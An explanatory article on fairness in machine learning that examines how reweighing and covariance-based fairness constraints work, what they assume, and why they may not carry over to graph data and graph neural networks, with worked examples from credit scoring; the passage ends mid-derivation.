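# Why reweighing and fairness constraints do not carry over directly to relational data

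## Relational data, group fairness and the i.i.d. assumption

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning that studies whether automated decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job interview, favour some groups of people over others. The groups differ in a sensitive attribute s, a characteristic such as sex, race or region on which the decision should not depend. Two standard methods for reducing this bias are reweighing and the covariance constraint. Reweighing, proposed by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, gives some training examples more weight than others. The covariance constraint, proposed by Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues, restricts where a model may draw the line between acceptance and rejection.

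Reweighing and fairness constraints were built for tables in which each row describes one person and the model predicts that person's outcome from that row alone. People are also linked to friends, employers and business partners, and many newer models use those links as well. Data that includes links between examples is called relational data. Researchers often say that fairness methods built for tables do not transfer to relational data, but this statement combines several claims of very different strength.

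### Credit scores that depend on other people

A traditional credit score is based on the applicant's own debts and payment record. *Credit Scoring with Social Network Data* (Wei, Yildirim and colleagues, 2016) describes the company Lenddo, which reportedly scored applicants partly on who their online friends were and what it could learn about those friends.

Their mathematical model shows why a lender might want to use data about an applicant's friends. Every person has a hidden creditworthiness, the lender sees one noisy signal of it per person, and people of similar creditworthiness are more likely to become friends. If two people are each other's only friend and the precision of the signal is 1, the lender's best estimate for either of them is two thirds of their own signal plus one third of the friend's. An applicant with a signal of 1 therefore gets an estimate of 2 if the friend's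 signal is 4, but 0 if the friend's signal is −2. The lender is not making a mistake by giving different estimates to applicants with identical records, because under the model's assumptions the friend's signal is real evidence of the applicant's creditworthiness.

Real lending data shows the same pattern. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Financial Default Prediction via Motif-preserving Graph Neural Network with Curriculum Learning*, examined about 1 million users of a Chinese online lender. Friends of people who had defaulted on a loan defaulted 2.6 to 4.1 times as often as friends of people who had not, depending on the type of loan. For trading contacts, the ratio was 6.7 to 8.9.

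Such links can also widen access to credit. *DefaultGNN* (2026) added risk scores based on transactions between firms to a licensed credit rating agency's model and simulated the resulting lending decisions. The approval rate for sole proprietors rose from 36.13% to 47.24%, while the default rate among those approved fell slightly, from 0.14% to 0.11%.

Whether scoring people by their contacts harms particular groups is a separate question, and the literature sometimes overstates the evidence on it. A survey by Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2022), *Fairness Amidst Non-IID Graph Data*, cites the article on social credit scoring as having shown discrimination against specific groups. That article is a theoretical analysis. The discrimination it considers is mainly against people of low creditworthiness, and it finds conditions under which network scoring would help them.

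European law now rules out part of this practice. As the European Parliament summarises it, the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive does not count social networks as an external source for checking whether a consumer can repay. The new rules took effect on 20 November 2026, according to a Greek-language Cyprus News Agency report (Pitsilloudis, 2026). Other links between borrowers remain, and *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (2026) lists shared employers, addresses and devices among those through which defaults may be correlated.

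### Graphs, and the two halves of "i.i.d."

Relational data is usually represented as a graph, which consists of objects, called nodes, and links between pairs of them, called edges. In the lending case, the nodes are people and an edge might mean friendship. *Introduction*, the first chapter of William Hamilton's textbook *Graph Representation Learning* (2020), defines homophily as the tendency of nodes to share attributes with their neighbours, the nodes they share an edge with. Homophily depends on which attribute is considered, so the same friendships can be strongly homophilous by age but tend to join people of different genders. Hamilton notes that many social networks show this pattern for gender.

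Most machine learning methods assume that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). These are separate conditions, and linked data can violate them in different ways.

Examples are independent if knowing one of them leaves the probabilities for all the others unchanged. For the labels $y_i$ and $y_j$ of two people this means

$$P(y_i, y_j) = P(y_i)\,P(y_j).$$

The default figures above show that friends' defaults are not independent, because learning that one friend has defaulted should raise the other's estimated probability of default. This is true whether one default caused the other or similar people became friends.

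Examples are identically distributed if the same random process produced each of them. Zhang and colleagues hold that graph data also violates this assumption, because people differ in how many connections they have and to whom. Such differences alone are not a violation, since people in a table can differ in income and still be identically distributed. The argument also has to consider what the model receives as input once the graph is fixed. Suppose that input is the average income of a person's contacts, and that each contact's income is an independent draw from the same distribution, with variance $\sigma^2$. For someone with $d$ contacts, the average has variance $\sigma^2/d$. The input for a person with 100 contacts therefore has a hundredth of the variance of the input for a person with one contact, so the two inputs follow different distributions.

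According to Hamilton, assuming independence lets a modeller ignore dependencies between examples, and assuming identical distribution gives grounds for expecting the model to work on new examples. Fairness research adopted both assumptions. In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) still counts treating individuals as isolated data points among the field's main limitations.

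*Graph Based Relational Features for Collective Classification* (2017) argues that relational information can go into each example's own features, such as a column for the share of a person's contacts who have defaulted. Given that column, one person's label may give no further information about another's, in which case the i.i.d. assumption holds. This approach is legitimate and practitioners use it constantly, but it works only if the added columns capture everything that passes along the edges. It also leaves some dependence in the features, because two people with a friend in common now have rows that both contain that friend's data.

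### Message passing

A graph neural network (GNN) builds such neighbour features automatically. It is a neural network that uses message passing, which means that it computes a list of numbers for each node by repeatedly combining the node's own list with those of its neighbours. Vasileiou, Stoll and Morris (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction*, write one round as

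$$h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{UPD}^{(t)}\Big(h_v^{(t-1)},\ \mathrm{AGG}^{(t)}\big(\{h_u^{(t-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big)\Big).$$

Here $h_v^{(t)}$ is the list for node $v$ after round $t$, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. AGG combines the neighbours' lists into one, for example by adding or averaging them, and UPD merges the result with the node's own list. At round zero, the list is the node's features.

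The simplest version averages each node's features with those of its neighbours. For example, four loan applicants might form a line of friendships in which Ana knows Ben, Ben knows Cleo, and Cleo knows Dev. Their only feature is income in thousands.

| Applicant | Friends | Own income | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | 30 | (30 + 15) / 2 = 22.5 | 28.8 |
| Ben | Ana, Cleo | 15 | (15 + 30 + 60) / 3 = 35 | 30.8 |
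| Cleo | Ben, Dev | 60 | (60 + 15 + 30) / 3 = 35 | 38.3 |
| Dev | Cleo | 30 | (30 + 60) / 2 = 45 | 40 |

Ana and Dev earn the same, yet after one round Dev's number is twice Ana's. Ben and Cleo now have the same number, although their incomes differ by a factor of four. If a lender approved everyone above 40 after one round, a fall in Cleo's income from 60 to 45 would lower Dev's number to 37.5, and Dev would be denied the loan. After the second round, Ana's number also depends on Cleo's income, through Ben, although Ana and Cleo have never met. In general, after $k$ rounds a node's numbers depend on everyone within $k$ steps.

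Actual GNNs are less crude. *The Graph Neural Network Model*, a later chapter of Hamilton's textbook, describes a basic model that multiplies a node's own numbers by one set of weights and the sum of its neighbours' numbers by another, adds the two results, and applies a simple nonlinear function. Training sets the weights, so the model can distinguish Ben from Cleo if that helps its predictions. The graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard kind of GNN, uses the same weights for a node and its neighbours. It divides what node $u$ contributes to node $v$ by $\sqrt{|N(u)|\,|N(v)|}$, which reduces contributions from nodes with very many links.

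Setting the neighbour weights in the basic model to zero turns it into a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that uses only a node's own features, not the edges. Comparing a GNN with an MLP trained on the same people indicates how much of the GNN's accuracy or unfairness comes from using information about neighbours.

### Two measures of group fairness

Most experiments on fairness in graphs report the same two numbers. Write $y$ for the true label (1 if the person would repay) and $\hat y$ for the prediction (1 if the lender approves). The statistical parity gap, as Dong, Ma and colleagues (2022) define it in *Fairness in Graph Mining*, is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. With $q_g = P(\hat y = 1 \mid s = g)$ as the approval rate in group $g$, it is

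$$\Delta_{SP} = |q_0 - q_1|.$$

The equal opportunity gap is the same difference, counted only among people whose true label is positive. Write $r_g = P(\hat y = 1 \mid s = g, y = 1)$ for the approval rate among those members of group $g$ who would repay. Then

$$\Delta_{EO} = |r_0 - r_1|.$$

Reducing the statistical parity gap can widen the equal opportunity gap. Suppose each group has ten applicants, of whom eight would repay in group 0 and four in group 1. The lender approves six people in group 0 and three in group 1, all of whom would repay. The statistical parity gap is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The equal opportunity gap is zero, because the lender has approved three quarters of the applicants who would repay in each group (six of eight, and three of four). The lender could close the statistical parity gap by approving three more people in group 1, but only one of the remaining applicants there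 would repay, so the other two approvals would go to people who would default. The equal opportunity gap would then rise to 0.25, because the lender would have approved everyone in group 1 who would repay but still only three quarters of those in group 0.

Neither formula includes the graph's edges. A researcher needs only the predictions, the group memberships and, for equal opportunity, the true labels, so both gaps can be computed for a GNN exactly as for an MLP. Zhang and colleagues list several graph studies that do this. It makes methods easy to compare, but it also means that two quite different patterns of friendship get the same score whenever the predictions are the same.

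### Predicting for known and for new people

"Test data" has two meanings on a graph. In transductive prediction, the people whose labels the model must predict are already nodes of the graph used in training. Their labels are missing, but their features and edges are used in message passing, so they influence the trained model through their neighbours. In inductive prediction, the model is applied to new nodes or an entirely new graph. *Graph Neural Networks in Practice*, also from Hamilton's textbook, uses "inductive" only for test nodes that are completely unobserved during training, along with all their edges. A lender predicts transductively when it fills in missing risk labels among its current users, and inductively when it takes its model to another country.

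Whether a setting is inductive or transductive determines whom a guarantee covers. In the definitions that Vasileiou and colleagues use, the inductive case starts from an unknown distribution, and the error is the distance between the average loss on the training sample and the expected loss over that distribution. The transductive case starts from a fixed collection of $m$ labelled and $u$ unlabelled examples, with no underlying distribution. The only randomness is in which $m$ examples get labels, and the error is the distance between the average losses on the labelled and unlabelled parts. A transductive guarantee therefore covers only the remaining members of a known population.

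### Four meanings of "does not transfer"

The statement that fairness methods for i.i.d. data do not transfer to graphs combines four logically separate claims. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

1. The method cannot be run. The textbook *Deep Learning on Graphs*, by Yao Ma and Jiliang Tang, comes close to this when it reasons that nodes are not i.i.d. and that traditional techniques therefore "cannot be directly applied". Read literally, the claim is easy to doubt. The usual training loss of a GNN is a sum with one term per labelled node, and nothing prevents a programmer from putting a weight on each term.

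2. The method runs but no longer removes the bias. Dong and colleagues give a toy example in which the node features are evenly spread across two groups and message passing over a segregated graph still produces different outputs for each. A correction that looks only at individual records might miss a difference that arises in this way. Only experiments can settle how often it does, and they are mixed: in several of them simple reweighing has kept pace with methods designed for graphs.

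3. The method's guarantee no longer holds for unseen people. A constraint that a model satisfies on its training data carries over to new people by a statistical argument, and the argument normally assumes independent examples. According to Vasileiou and colleagues, many existing analyses of node prediction make that assumption although the graph contradicts it. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026), a thesis, still lists a theory that accounts for the dependence as work to be done. A failure of this kind could leave the measured gaps on a test set looking perfectly good.

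4. The method measures the wrong thing. Both gaps compare outcomes between groups, and Dong and colleagues object that fairness notions of this type cannot register a bias in the links themselves, such as a graph in which edges within groups far outnumber edges between them. If that is right, a method could drive both gaps to zero, for new people as well as old, and leave the unfairness in the links untouched.

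## What reweighing and fairness constraints do, and what they assume

Reweighing changes only the training data, while the covariance constraint changes only the learning algorithm. Each method has a provable property on an ordinary table, but neither property guarantees equal approval rates for new applicants. Because this weakness already exists in the table, it would be a mistake to attribute it to the graph.

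### How reweighing sets the weights

Calders, Kamiran and Mykola Pechenizkiy introduced reweighing in *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009). *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) gives a fuller account. Its example has ten job applicants, five men and five women. The company hired four of the men (80%) and two of the women (40%).

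If hiring had nothing to do with sex, the share of applicants who are both female and hired would be the product of the two separate shares. Half of the applicants are women and the company hired six of the ten, so one would expect 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The actual share is 0.2. Reweighing multiplies each hired woman by whatever factor turns 0.2 into 0.3, and does the same for the other combinations. For a sensitive attribute $s$ and a label $y$, the weight $W$ must satisfy

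$$W(s,y)\,P(s,y) = P(s)\,P(y), \qquad\text{so}\qquad W(s,y) = \frac{P(s)\,P(y)}{P(s,y)}.$$

All the probabilities are shares of the training data.

| Applicants | Number | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Total weight | Jobs they applied for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 3 | board (3), healthcare (1) |
| Rejected men | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | healthcare (1) |
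| Hired women | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3 | board (1), healthcare (1) |
| Rejected women | 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 2 | education (3) |

After weighting, each group has a total weight of 5, of which 3 belongs to hired applicants. Both groups therefore have a weighted hiring rate of 60%. The same thing happens in any table, because the weighted rate of positive labels in group $s$ is

$$\frac{W(s,1)P(s,1)}{W(s,1)P(s,1)+W(s,0)P(s,0)} = \frac{P(s)P(y=1)}{P(s)} = P(y=1),$$

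which does not depend on $s$. In the weighted training data, label and sensitive attribute are exactly independent.

The weights also leave the size of each group and the overall hiring rate unchanged. Kamiran and Calders want this because a bank or a university often has a fixed number of loans or places to give. The formula fails only when a combination of group and outcome is empty. If the company had hired no women, the weight for hired women would require division by zero.

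The proof is arithmetic on a finite table, so it does not depend on where the rows came from and would hold even if all ten applicants were friends.

A learning algorithm normally minimises the sum of its errors over the training examples. With reweighing it minimises

$$\sum_i W(s_i,y_i)\,\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is the record of person $i$, $f(x_i)$ is the model's output and $\ell$ measures the error. Turning down a woman whom the company hired now costs twice as much as turning down a man whom it hired (1.5 against 0.75). Accepting a man whom the company rejected costs three times as much as accepting a woman whom it rejected. Some algorithms cannot use weights, and for those Kamiran and Calders draw a new training set in which each combination has the size that the weights would give it.

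### Balanced labels do not guarantee balanced predictions

The company will apply the trained model to new applicants, not to the people in the weighted table. New applicants have no weights, and the company usually won't let the model use their sex. Kamiran and Calders argue that a model trained on balanced data is likely to make more balanced predictions, and they test this instead of trying to prove it.

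The ten applicants show how reweighing can fail. Suppose the only feature is the job each person applied for, and the model predicts whichever label has more total weight for that job. The company hired everyone who applied for a board position, so the model accepts all board applicants. In healthcare, the hired applicants have a total weight of 2.25 and the one rejected applicant has a weight of 2, so the model accepts all healthcare applicants too. It rejects everyone in education. Across the same ten people, the model accepts all five men and two of the five women, a gap of 60 percentage points, compared with 40 in the company's own decisions. Training without weights would have produced the same model.

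Job type acts as a proxy, a feature that indirectly reveals the sensitive attribute. All the applicants for education jobs are rejected women, and no positive weights can change the majority in a category that contains only one label. In healthcare, where the labels are mixed, the weights lower the estimated chance of being hired from 67% to 53%, which is not enough to change a decision.

Reweighing makes the label independent of the sensitive attribute, but the model predicts from the features, which may still be related to that attribute. If sex were the only feature, both groups would have a 60% hiring rate after reweighing and would get the same prediction. If the features were unrelated to sex, the two groups would get equal predictions even without weights. Most real tables fall between these cases, and how much reweighing helps them has to be tested.

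Deleting the sensitive attribute does not reliably solve the problem of proxies either. Kamiran and Calders trained decision trees, which classify people through a sequence of simple questions, with and without the attribute on four unmodified datasets. The table gives the statistical parity gaps in percentage points, starting with the dataset where deletion helped most.

| Dataset | Change after deletion | Gap without the attribute | Gap with it |
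|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census of 2001 | −16.99 | 17.92 | 34.91 |
| Communities and Crimes | −2.07 | 38.07 | 40.14 |
| German credit | −1.77 | 9.32 | 11.09 |
| Census Income | +0.17 | 16.65 | 16.48 |

Only in the Dutch census did deletion make a large difference, and even there about half of the gap remained.

### The first large tests of reweighing

Kamiran and Calders ran their main experiment on Census Income, a set of 48,842 records labelled by whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The sensitive attribute was sex, and the share of high earners was 19.45 percentage points higher among men than among women. They split the data into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine, modifying only the training data. The models were decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers (which treat the features as unrelated once the label is known) and nearest-neighbour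 classifiers, which give a person the majority label of the most similar records.

Reweighing reduced the gap and kept accuracy high, but it did less well than two related methods in the same paper, massaging and preferential sampling. Massaging changes the labels of a few borderline people, while preferential sampling duplicates or removes borderline people. The paper plots the results for reweighing, but the exact figures in its text are for preferential sampling. With a classifier that used the seven most similar records, preferential sampling cut the gap from 17.93% to 0.11%. With a decision tree that could also use sex when predicting, it cut the gap from 16.48% to 3.32%, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%.

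They repeated the tests on 60,420 records from the Dutch census and on 1,994 American communities. The gaps started at around 40% and again fell considerably, with little loss of accuracy. Across their experiments, this kind of preprocessing worked better with unstable classifiers, which respond strongly to small changes in the training data.

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when accuracy is measured against the original labels. Kamiran and Calders prove that if a model starts out perfectly accurate and must keep the same overall share of positive predictions, each point of gap removed lowers accuracy by at least $2p(1-p)$ points, where $p$ is one group's share of the population. For the ten applicants this is half a point, so closing the 40-point gap lowers accuracy by 20 points, or two decisions out of ten. The model has to reject one man whom the company hired and accept one woman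 whom the company rejected. If the company's decisions were biased, these two changes may be improvements, even though they count as errors.

### The covariance constraint

A more direct approach would be to look for the most accurate model among those with a small statistical parity gap. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) explain in *Fairness Constraints* why this is hard. The gap depends only on which side of the decision boundary each person falls, so moving the boundary slightly usually leaves the gap unchanged, but the gap jumps when the boundary passes someone. An algorithm that improves a model in small steps therefore can't use the gap to choose its next step.

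A fairness constraint can also make the set of permitted models non-convex. A set is convex if every point between two of its members also belongs to it. Convexity matters because, when both the training loss and the permitted set are convex, a solution that no small step can improve is also the best solution overall. Suppose that two men have scores of 1 and 4, two women have scores of 2 and 3, and the model accepts everyone above a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.5 accepts all four people, and a cut-off of 2.5 accepts one man and one woman, so men and women have equal acceptance rates at both cut-offs. Halfway between them, a cut-off of 1.5 accepts one man and both women, so the acceptance rates differ by 0.5. The set of cut-offs with equal acceptance rates is therefore not convex.

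Zafar and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no decision with the signed distance $d(x_i)$ between person $i$ and the boundary. It is positive for people whom the model accepts and negative for people whom it rejects. With $N$ people in the training data and $\bar s$ the mean of the sensitive attribute, the constraint is

$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-\bar s)\,d(x_i)\right| \le c.$$

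The sum divided by $N$ is the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the distance. A small $c$ makes the constraint strict.

The expression is easier to interpret when $s$ is 0 or 1. Write $p$ for the share of people with $s=1$, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ for the average distances in the two groups. Each person with $s=1$ enters the sum with a factor of $1-p$ and each person with $s=0$ with a factor of $-p$, so the covariance equals

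$$p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0).$$

The constraint is thus a limit on the difference between the groups' average scores.

In a linear classifier, $d(x)$ is $\theta^{\top}x$, a sum of the features weighted by $\theta$, so the difference $m_1-m_0$ is $\theta^{\top}(\bar x_1-\bar x_0)$, where $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_0$ are the average features of the two groups. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) derives the same constraint this way. The training data fix the feature averages, so the covariance is a linear function of $\theta$. If two sets of weights both keep it between $-c$ and $c$, so does any weighted average of them. The permitted weights therefore form a convex set, and adding the constraint to logistic regression, a linear classifier with a convex loss, keeps the problem convex.

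Zafar and colleagues give the reason slightly differently, saying that the distance is a convex function of the weights. Convexity alone would not be enough, because the constraint subtracts one group's distances from the other's and sets both an upper and a lower limit on the result. *Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) notes the same difficulty, that the two halves of a parity constraint oppose each other. If the distance is linear in the weights, both halves are convex constraints. The output of a neural network is not linear in its weights, so a developer using an MLP can still compute the covariance and penalise it, but is no longer guaranteed to find the best permitted model.

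### Zero covariance is not equal approval

A model can give two groups the same average score and still accept them at very different rates. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2019), a longer version of the work, gives an example with six women and ten men. Five of the women are narrowly rejected, at a distance of −1 from the boundary, and the sixth is accepted at 5, which offsets the other five and makes the women's average zero. Half of the men are on each side, and their average is also zero. The covariance is therefore zero, yet the model accepts 50% of the men and 17% of the women.

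This happens because the constraint depends on how far people are from the boundary, whereas an approval counts the same at any distance. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes the method as a linear relaxation, which replaces an indicator (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection) with the raw score.

The covariance also does not depend on the position of the cut-off, as *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* observes. Moving the cut-off adds the same amount to everybody's distance, so the difference between the averages does not change. Suppose that the men in the example are at −1 and 1. If the cut-off were raised to 2, the model would reject all the men and accept one woman, and if it were lowered to −2, the model would accept everybody. The covariance is zero at the original cut-off and at both of the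 new ones, but the gap in acceptance rates is 17 percentage points at the original cut-off, 33 at 2 and 0 at −2.

Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that zero covariance does not imply equal approval rates, and for this reason call the covariance a proxy for unfairness. They also say that equal approval rates imply a covariance close to zero in a large enough training set, which is not true in general. If half of one group is at −1 and half at 1, while half of the other is at −1 and half at 10, both approval rates are 50%, but the average distances are 0 and 4.5, so the covariance is not zero. More data with the same pattern would not change this. The constraint can therefore admit models with unequal approval rates and exclude models with equal ones. If the whole distribution of distances is the same in both groups, which is a stronger condition, then the approval rates are equal and the covariance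 is zero.

Another weakness is that the constraint uses $\theta^{\top}x$ as the distance, without dividing it by the length of $\theta$ to get the geometric distance. Halving every weight therefore halves the covariance without changing any decision, so when $c$ is above zero a model can satisfy the constraint partly by becoming less confident. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) found a similar effect when comparing penalised logistic regressions. The weights that minimised the approximation by Zafar and colleagues were close to zero, which is fair only in the trivial sense that everyone gets nearly the same score.

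Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) show in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that models satisfying relaxed constraints can still be "surprisingly unfair", and they consider many existing relaxations unsatisfactory. But according to *Fair and Accurate Regression*, constraints closer to the true gap tend to produce models that place many people almost exactly on the decision boundary, where a slight change in the data can reverse decisions and undo the apparent fairness.

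### What the constraint achieved in tests

In their cleanest test, Zafar and colleagues generated 4,000 artificial people with two features each. They drew every label, feature and sensitive attribute at random from fixed distributions, so each person was independent of the others. Unconstrained logistic regression was 87% accurate and accepted 33% of one group and 74% of the other. A strict fairness constraint brought the acceptance rates to 50% and 51% but lowered accuracy to 74%. When the label and sensitive attribute were more strongly linked, the constraint moved the rates from 21% and 87% to 47% and 46%, and accuracy fell from 87% to 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

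They also tried a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries. On the data with the stronger link, a covariance limit of zero still left acceptance rates of 45% and 37%.

For real data they used two standard datasets. Adult is another name for Census Income, here with 45,222 people. Bank contains 41,188 clients of a bank, with a label for whether the client took out a term deposit and an age group (25 to 60, or outside that range) as the sensitive attribute. They split each dataset at random into 70% for training and 30% for testing, and averaged over five splits. Without a constraint, logistic regression gave these results:

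| Dataset | Accuracy | Positive predictions by group |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.6% | women 8%, men 26% |
| Bank | 91.1% | aged 25 to 60 6%, others 25% |

As the constraint tightened, the gap shrank in both datasets, almost identically on the test and training data. A gap of zero corresponded to a covariance of roughly zero. So the counterexamples above, though possible, were not typical of these two datasets.

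In a variant where the model could use the sensitive attribute when predicting, accuracy on Bank was 90.8% and the gap fell to 1 percentage point. On Adult, accuracy was 83.9%, but the gap fell only from 18 points to 9. A simple alternative that sets a separate cut-off for each group reduced the Adult gap to 1 point, with an accuracy of 82.8%.

The constraint closed the gaps differently on the two datasets. On Adult, the model accepted more women and fewer men. On Bank, it only withdrew positive predictions from the younger and older clients, which reduced accuracy less but benefited no one. Zafar and colleagues recognise that a bank would not want this and offer a second formulation, which minimises the covariance while limiting how much the training loss may rise. A variant of this formulation can protect chosen people from losing a positive prediction.

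The longer paper also adapts the constraint to errors by counting distances only for people whom the model misclassifies. Among people whose true label is positive, this targets the equal opportunity gap. On records of about 5,300 criminal defendants in Florida, an unconstrained model missed 32% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend and 61% of the white ones. The constraint reduced this gap from 29 points to 1, while accuracy fell from 66.4% to 65.6%. This version is no longer convex, so the solver is not guaranteed to find the best trade-off.

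No experiment in either group's papers compares reweighing with the covariance constraint. Zafar and colleagues used preferential sampling as their example of a method that modifies the training data, and it performed worst of the methods they tested. With it, the lower approval rate was always less than 80% of the higher one, which is below the threshold that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports. Kamiran and Calders had found it to be among the best methods. The choice of model may explain part of the difference, since Zafar and colleagues used logistic regression and support vector machines, while the earlier work used decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

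### What each method assumes

The assumptions below run roughly from those that the authors state openly to those that they leave implicit.

1. The developer knows the sensitive attribute of everyone in the training data. Both groups of authors state this, and both want the model to do without the attribute when it makes decisions. Kamiran and Calders limit themselves to one attribute with two values. Zafar and colleagues allow several attributes and more than two values, with a separate constraint for each.

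2. The labels contain useful information, even if past decisions were biased. This too is stated. Zafar and colleagues remark that learning from completely biased labels would be pointless. Kamiran and Calders measure accuracy against the original labels and concede that this is debatable when a biased process produced them.

3. The model predicts each person's outcome from that person's record alone. Both groups write this into their definitions without discussing it: the classifier takes one row, and the distance is a function of $x_i$. Reweighing hardly depends on it, because the weight formula contains no predictions. The covariance constraint depends on it more, since the argument for convexity treats each group's average features as fixed. In a GNN, the distance for one person also depends on the records of neighbours.

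4. The same distribution produced the training data and the people to whom the model will apply. This is mostly implicit. Kamiran and Calders come closest to stating it when they suggest treating the dataset as a perfect description of the underlying distribution. In the experiments on real data it holds almost automatically, because the test set is a random part of the same dataset. One of their motivating cases does relax it in a limited way. Several interviewers survey patients in different regional hospitals and interpret the answers differently, and the proposed remedy is to treat the source of the data like a sensitive attribute.

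5. Each example is a separate draw. This is implicit in both methods. Kamiran and Calders justify their measure of discrimination with a two-sample t-test, a standard test for comparing two averages, which counts every applicant as an independent observation. Zafar and colleagues rely on the training set being "sufficiently large", which normally means that it contains many separate people. They ran into a shortage of such people in Adult, where one racial category had only 353 members and the constraint did not fully equalise its results. Linked records can create a similar shortage in a dataset that looks large.

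6. Individual records are enough to define unfairness. The authors state and defend their choice of measures, but the restriction itself is implicit. Kamiran and Calders consider differences, ratios and information-based measures, and Zafar and colleagues distinguish unequal treatment, unequal outcomes and unequal error rates. All of these use only the features, sensitive attributes, labels and predictions of individual people, so a link between two people can affect them only by changing one of those.

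## How message passing spreads the sensitive attribute

Deleting the sensitive attribute from a table leaves its proxies behind. On a graph, a model can also use the proxies in other people's records. Suppose incomes differ slightly between two regions. An applicant's own income is then a weak predictor of their region. But if most people have friends in their own region, the average income of 18 friends can predict it fairly well, and a GNN computes such averages automatically.

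### When averaging makes groups easier to tell apart

A simple case with two groups of equal size shows when this happens. A feature averages $m_1$ in group 1 and $m_0$ in group 0, and has standard deviation $\sigma$ within each group. The groups are easy to tell apart if the difference between their averages is large relative to $\sigma$, so the quantity to track is $(m_1-m_0)/\sigma$.

Now replace each person's value with the average over $d$ neighbours, of whom a share $h$ belong to the person's own group. The expected result is $hm_1+(1-h)m_0$ for someone in group 1 and $hm_0+(1-h)m_1$ for someone in group 0. The difference between the groups is therefore $(2h-1)(m_1-m_0)$, which is never larger than before. But averaging $d$ independent values also divides the noise by $\sqrt d$. The new separation is

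$$\frac{(2h-1)(m_1-m_0)}{\sigma/\sqrt d}=(2h-1)\sqrt d\;\cdot\;\frac{m_1-m_0}{\sigma}.$$

Message passing thus multiplies the separation by $(2h-1)\sqrt d$. The table gives this factor for three cases, along with the gap in approval rates for a lender that approves everyone above a cut-off halfway between the groups. The approval gaps assume that the noise follows a normal distribution and that the groups start half a standard deviation apart. Without averaging, this lender would approve 60% of one group and 40% of the other, a gap of 20 points.

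| Share from own group | Neighbours | Factor | Approval gap afterwards | Factor if the person's own value is included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 18 | 3.8 | 66 points | 3.9 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0.8 | 16 points | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 0 | 0 points | 0.2 |

Averaging over neighbours alone amplifies the separation in the first case, reduces it in the second and removes it in the third. The separation stays the same when the share of neighbours from a person's own group is $\tfrac12+\tfrac{1}{2\sqrt d}$, which is 75% for people with 4 neighbours, 62% for 18 and 55% for 100, so even mild homophily is enough to amplify it in a dense network. Very low shares have the same effect as very high ones. If only 5% of neighbours came from a person's own group, the difference would be as large as at 95% but with the opposite sign, and a model can learn the reversed relationship.

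The last column matters because a GCN averages a person's own value with the neighbours' values, which changes the factor to $((2h-1)d+1)/\sqrt{d+1}$. In the second case, this slightly amplifies the difference instead of reducing it, and in the third, a little of the difference remains.

The derivation assumes that everyone has the same number of neighbours and the same own-group share, and that the noise in different people's values is independent. Homophily makes independence doubtful, since neighbours tend to resemble each other in ways other than the sensitive attribute. If the noise in any two neighbours' values has a correlation of 0.1, the factor in the first case falls from 3.8 to 2.3, and it cannot exceed 2.8 however many neighbours each person has.

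Unequal numbers of neighbours can create a gap between groups even when the feature itself has none. Suppose both groups have the same average income, but people in one group have 4 friends each and people in the other have 16. The average income of a person's friends then varies twice as much in the first group. If a lender used only that average and set the cut-off half a standard deviation of individual income above the overall average, it would approve 16% of the first group and 2% of the second.

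### Two published analyses

*FMP* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2022) proves a condition of the same form. It considers random graphs in which people link to their own group with one probability and to the other group with another, and a GCN-like step that averages each person's value with their neighbors' values. It measures bias by an upper limit on the mutual information between the features and the sensitive attribute, which is how much the features reveal about the attribute. For two groups of equal size, the condition for amplification is roughly that the factor in the last column of the table exceeds 1.

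Message passing makes the groups more distinct only when homophily is strong enough, which they present as a correction to the common belief that it always does. Denser graphs meet this condition more easily, as do larger graphs of the same density, because each person has more neighbours. *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the work, omits the condition in its opening pages and claims, more broadly than the theorem supports, that GNNs are less fair than MLPs because neighbour aggregation amplifies bias.

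The earlier version also reports that, in the real datasets it examined, a larger share of links connects people in the same group than people with the same label. Averaging also strengthens the signal in features related to the label, and the same formula applies, with $h$ as the share of neighbours who have the person's own label. Accuracy and unfairness can therefore rise together, and if neighbours share a person's group more often than their label, the group signal gains more.

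Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *BeMap*, concentrated on the noise. They split each node's representation into a fair part and a "bias residual", $b_i$, and compare the residual with its group's centroid $\mu(v_i)$, the average residual of the group. Their measure of bias is one divided by the expected squared distance between the two. The idea is that tightly clustered groups overlap less, so a model can separate them more easily. For a node with $d_i$ neighbours, they derive

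$$\mathbb E\,\|b_i^{(l+1)}-\mu(v_i)\|^2=\mathbb E\!\left[\frac1{d_i}\right]\mathbb E\,\|b_i^{(l)}-\mu(v_i)\|^2 ,$$

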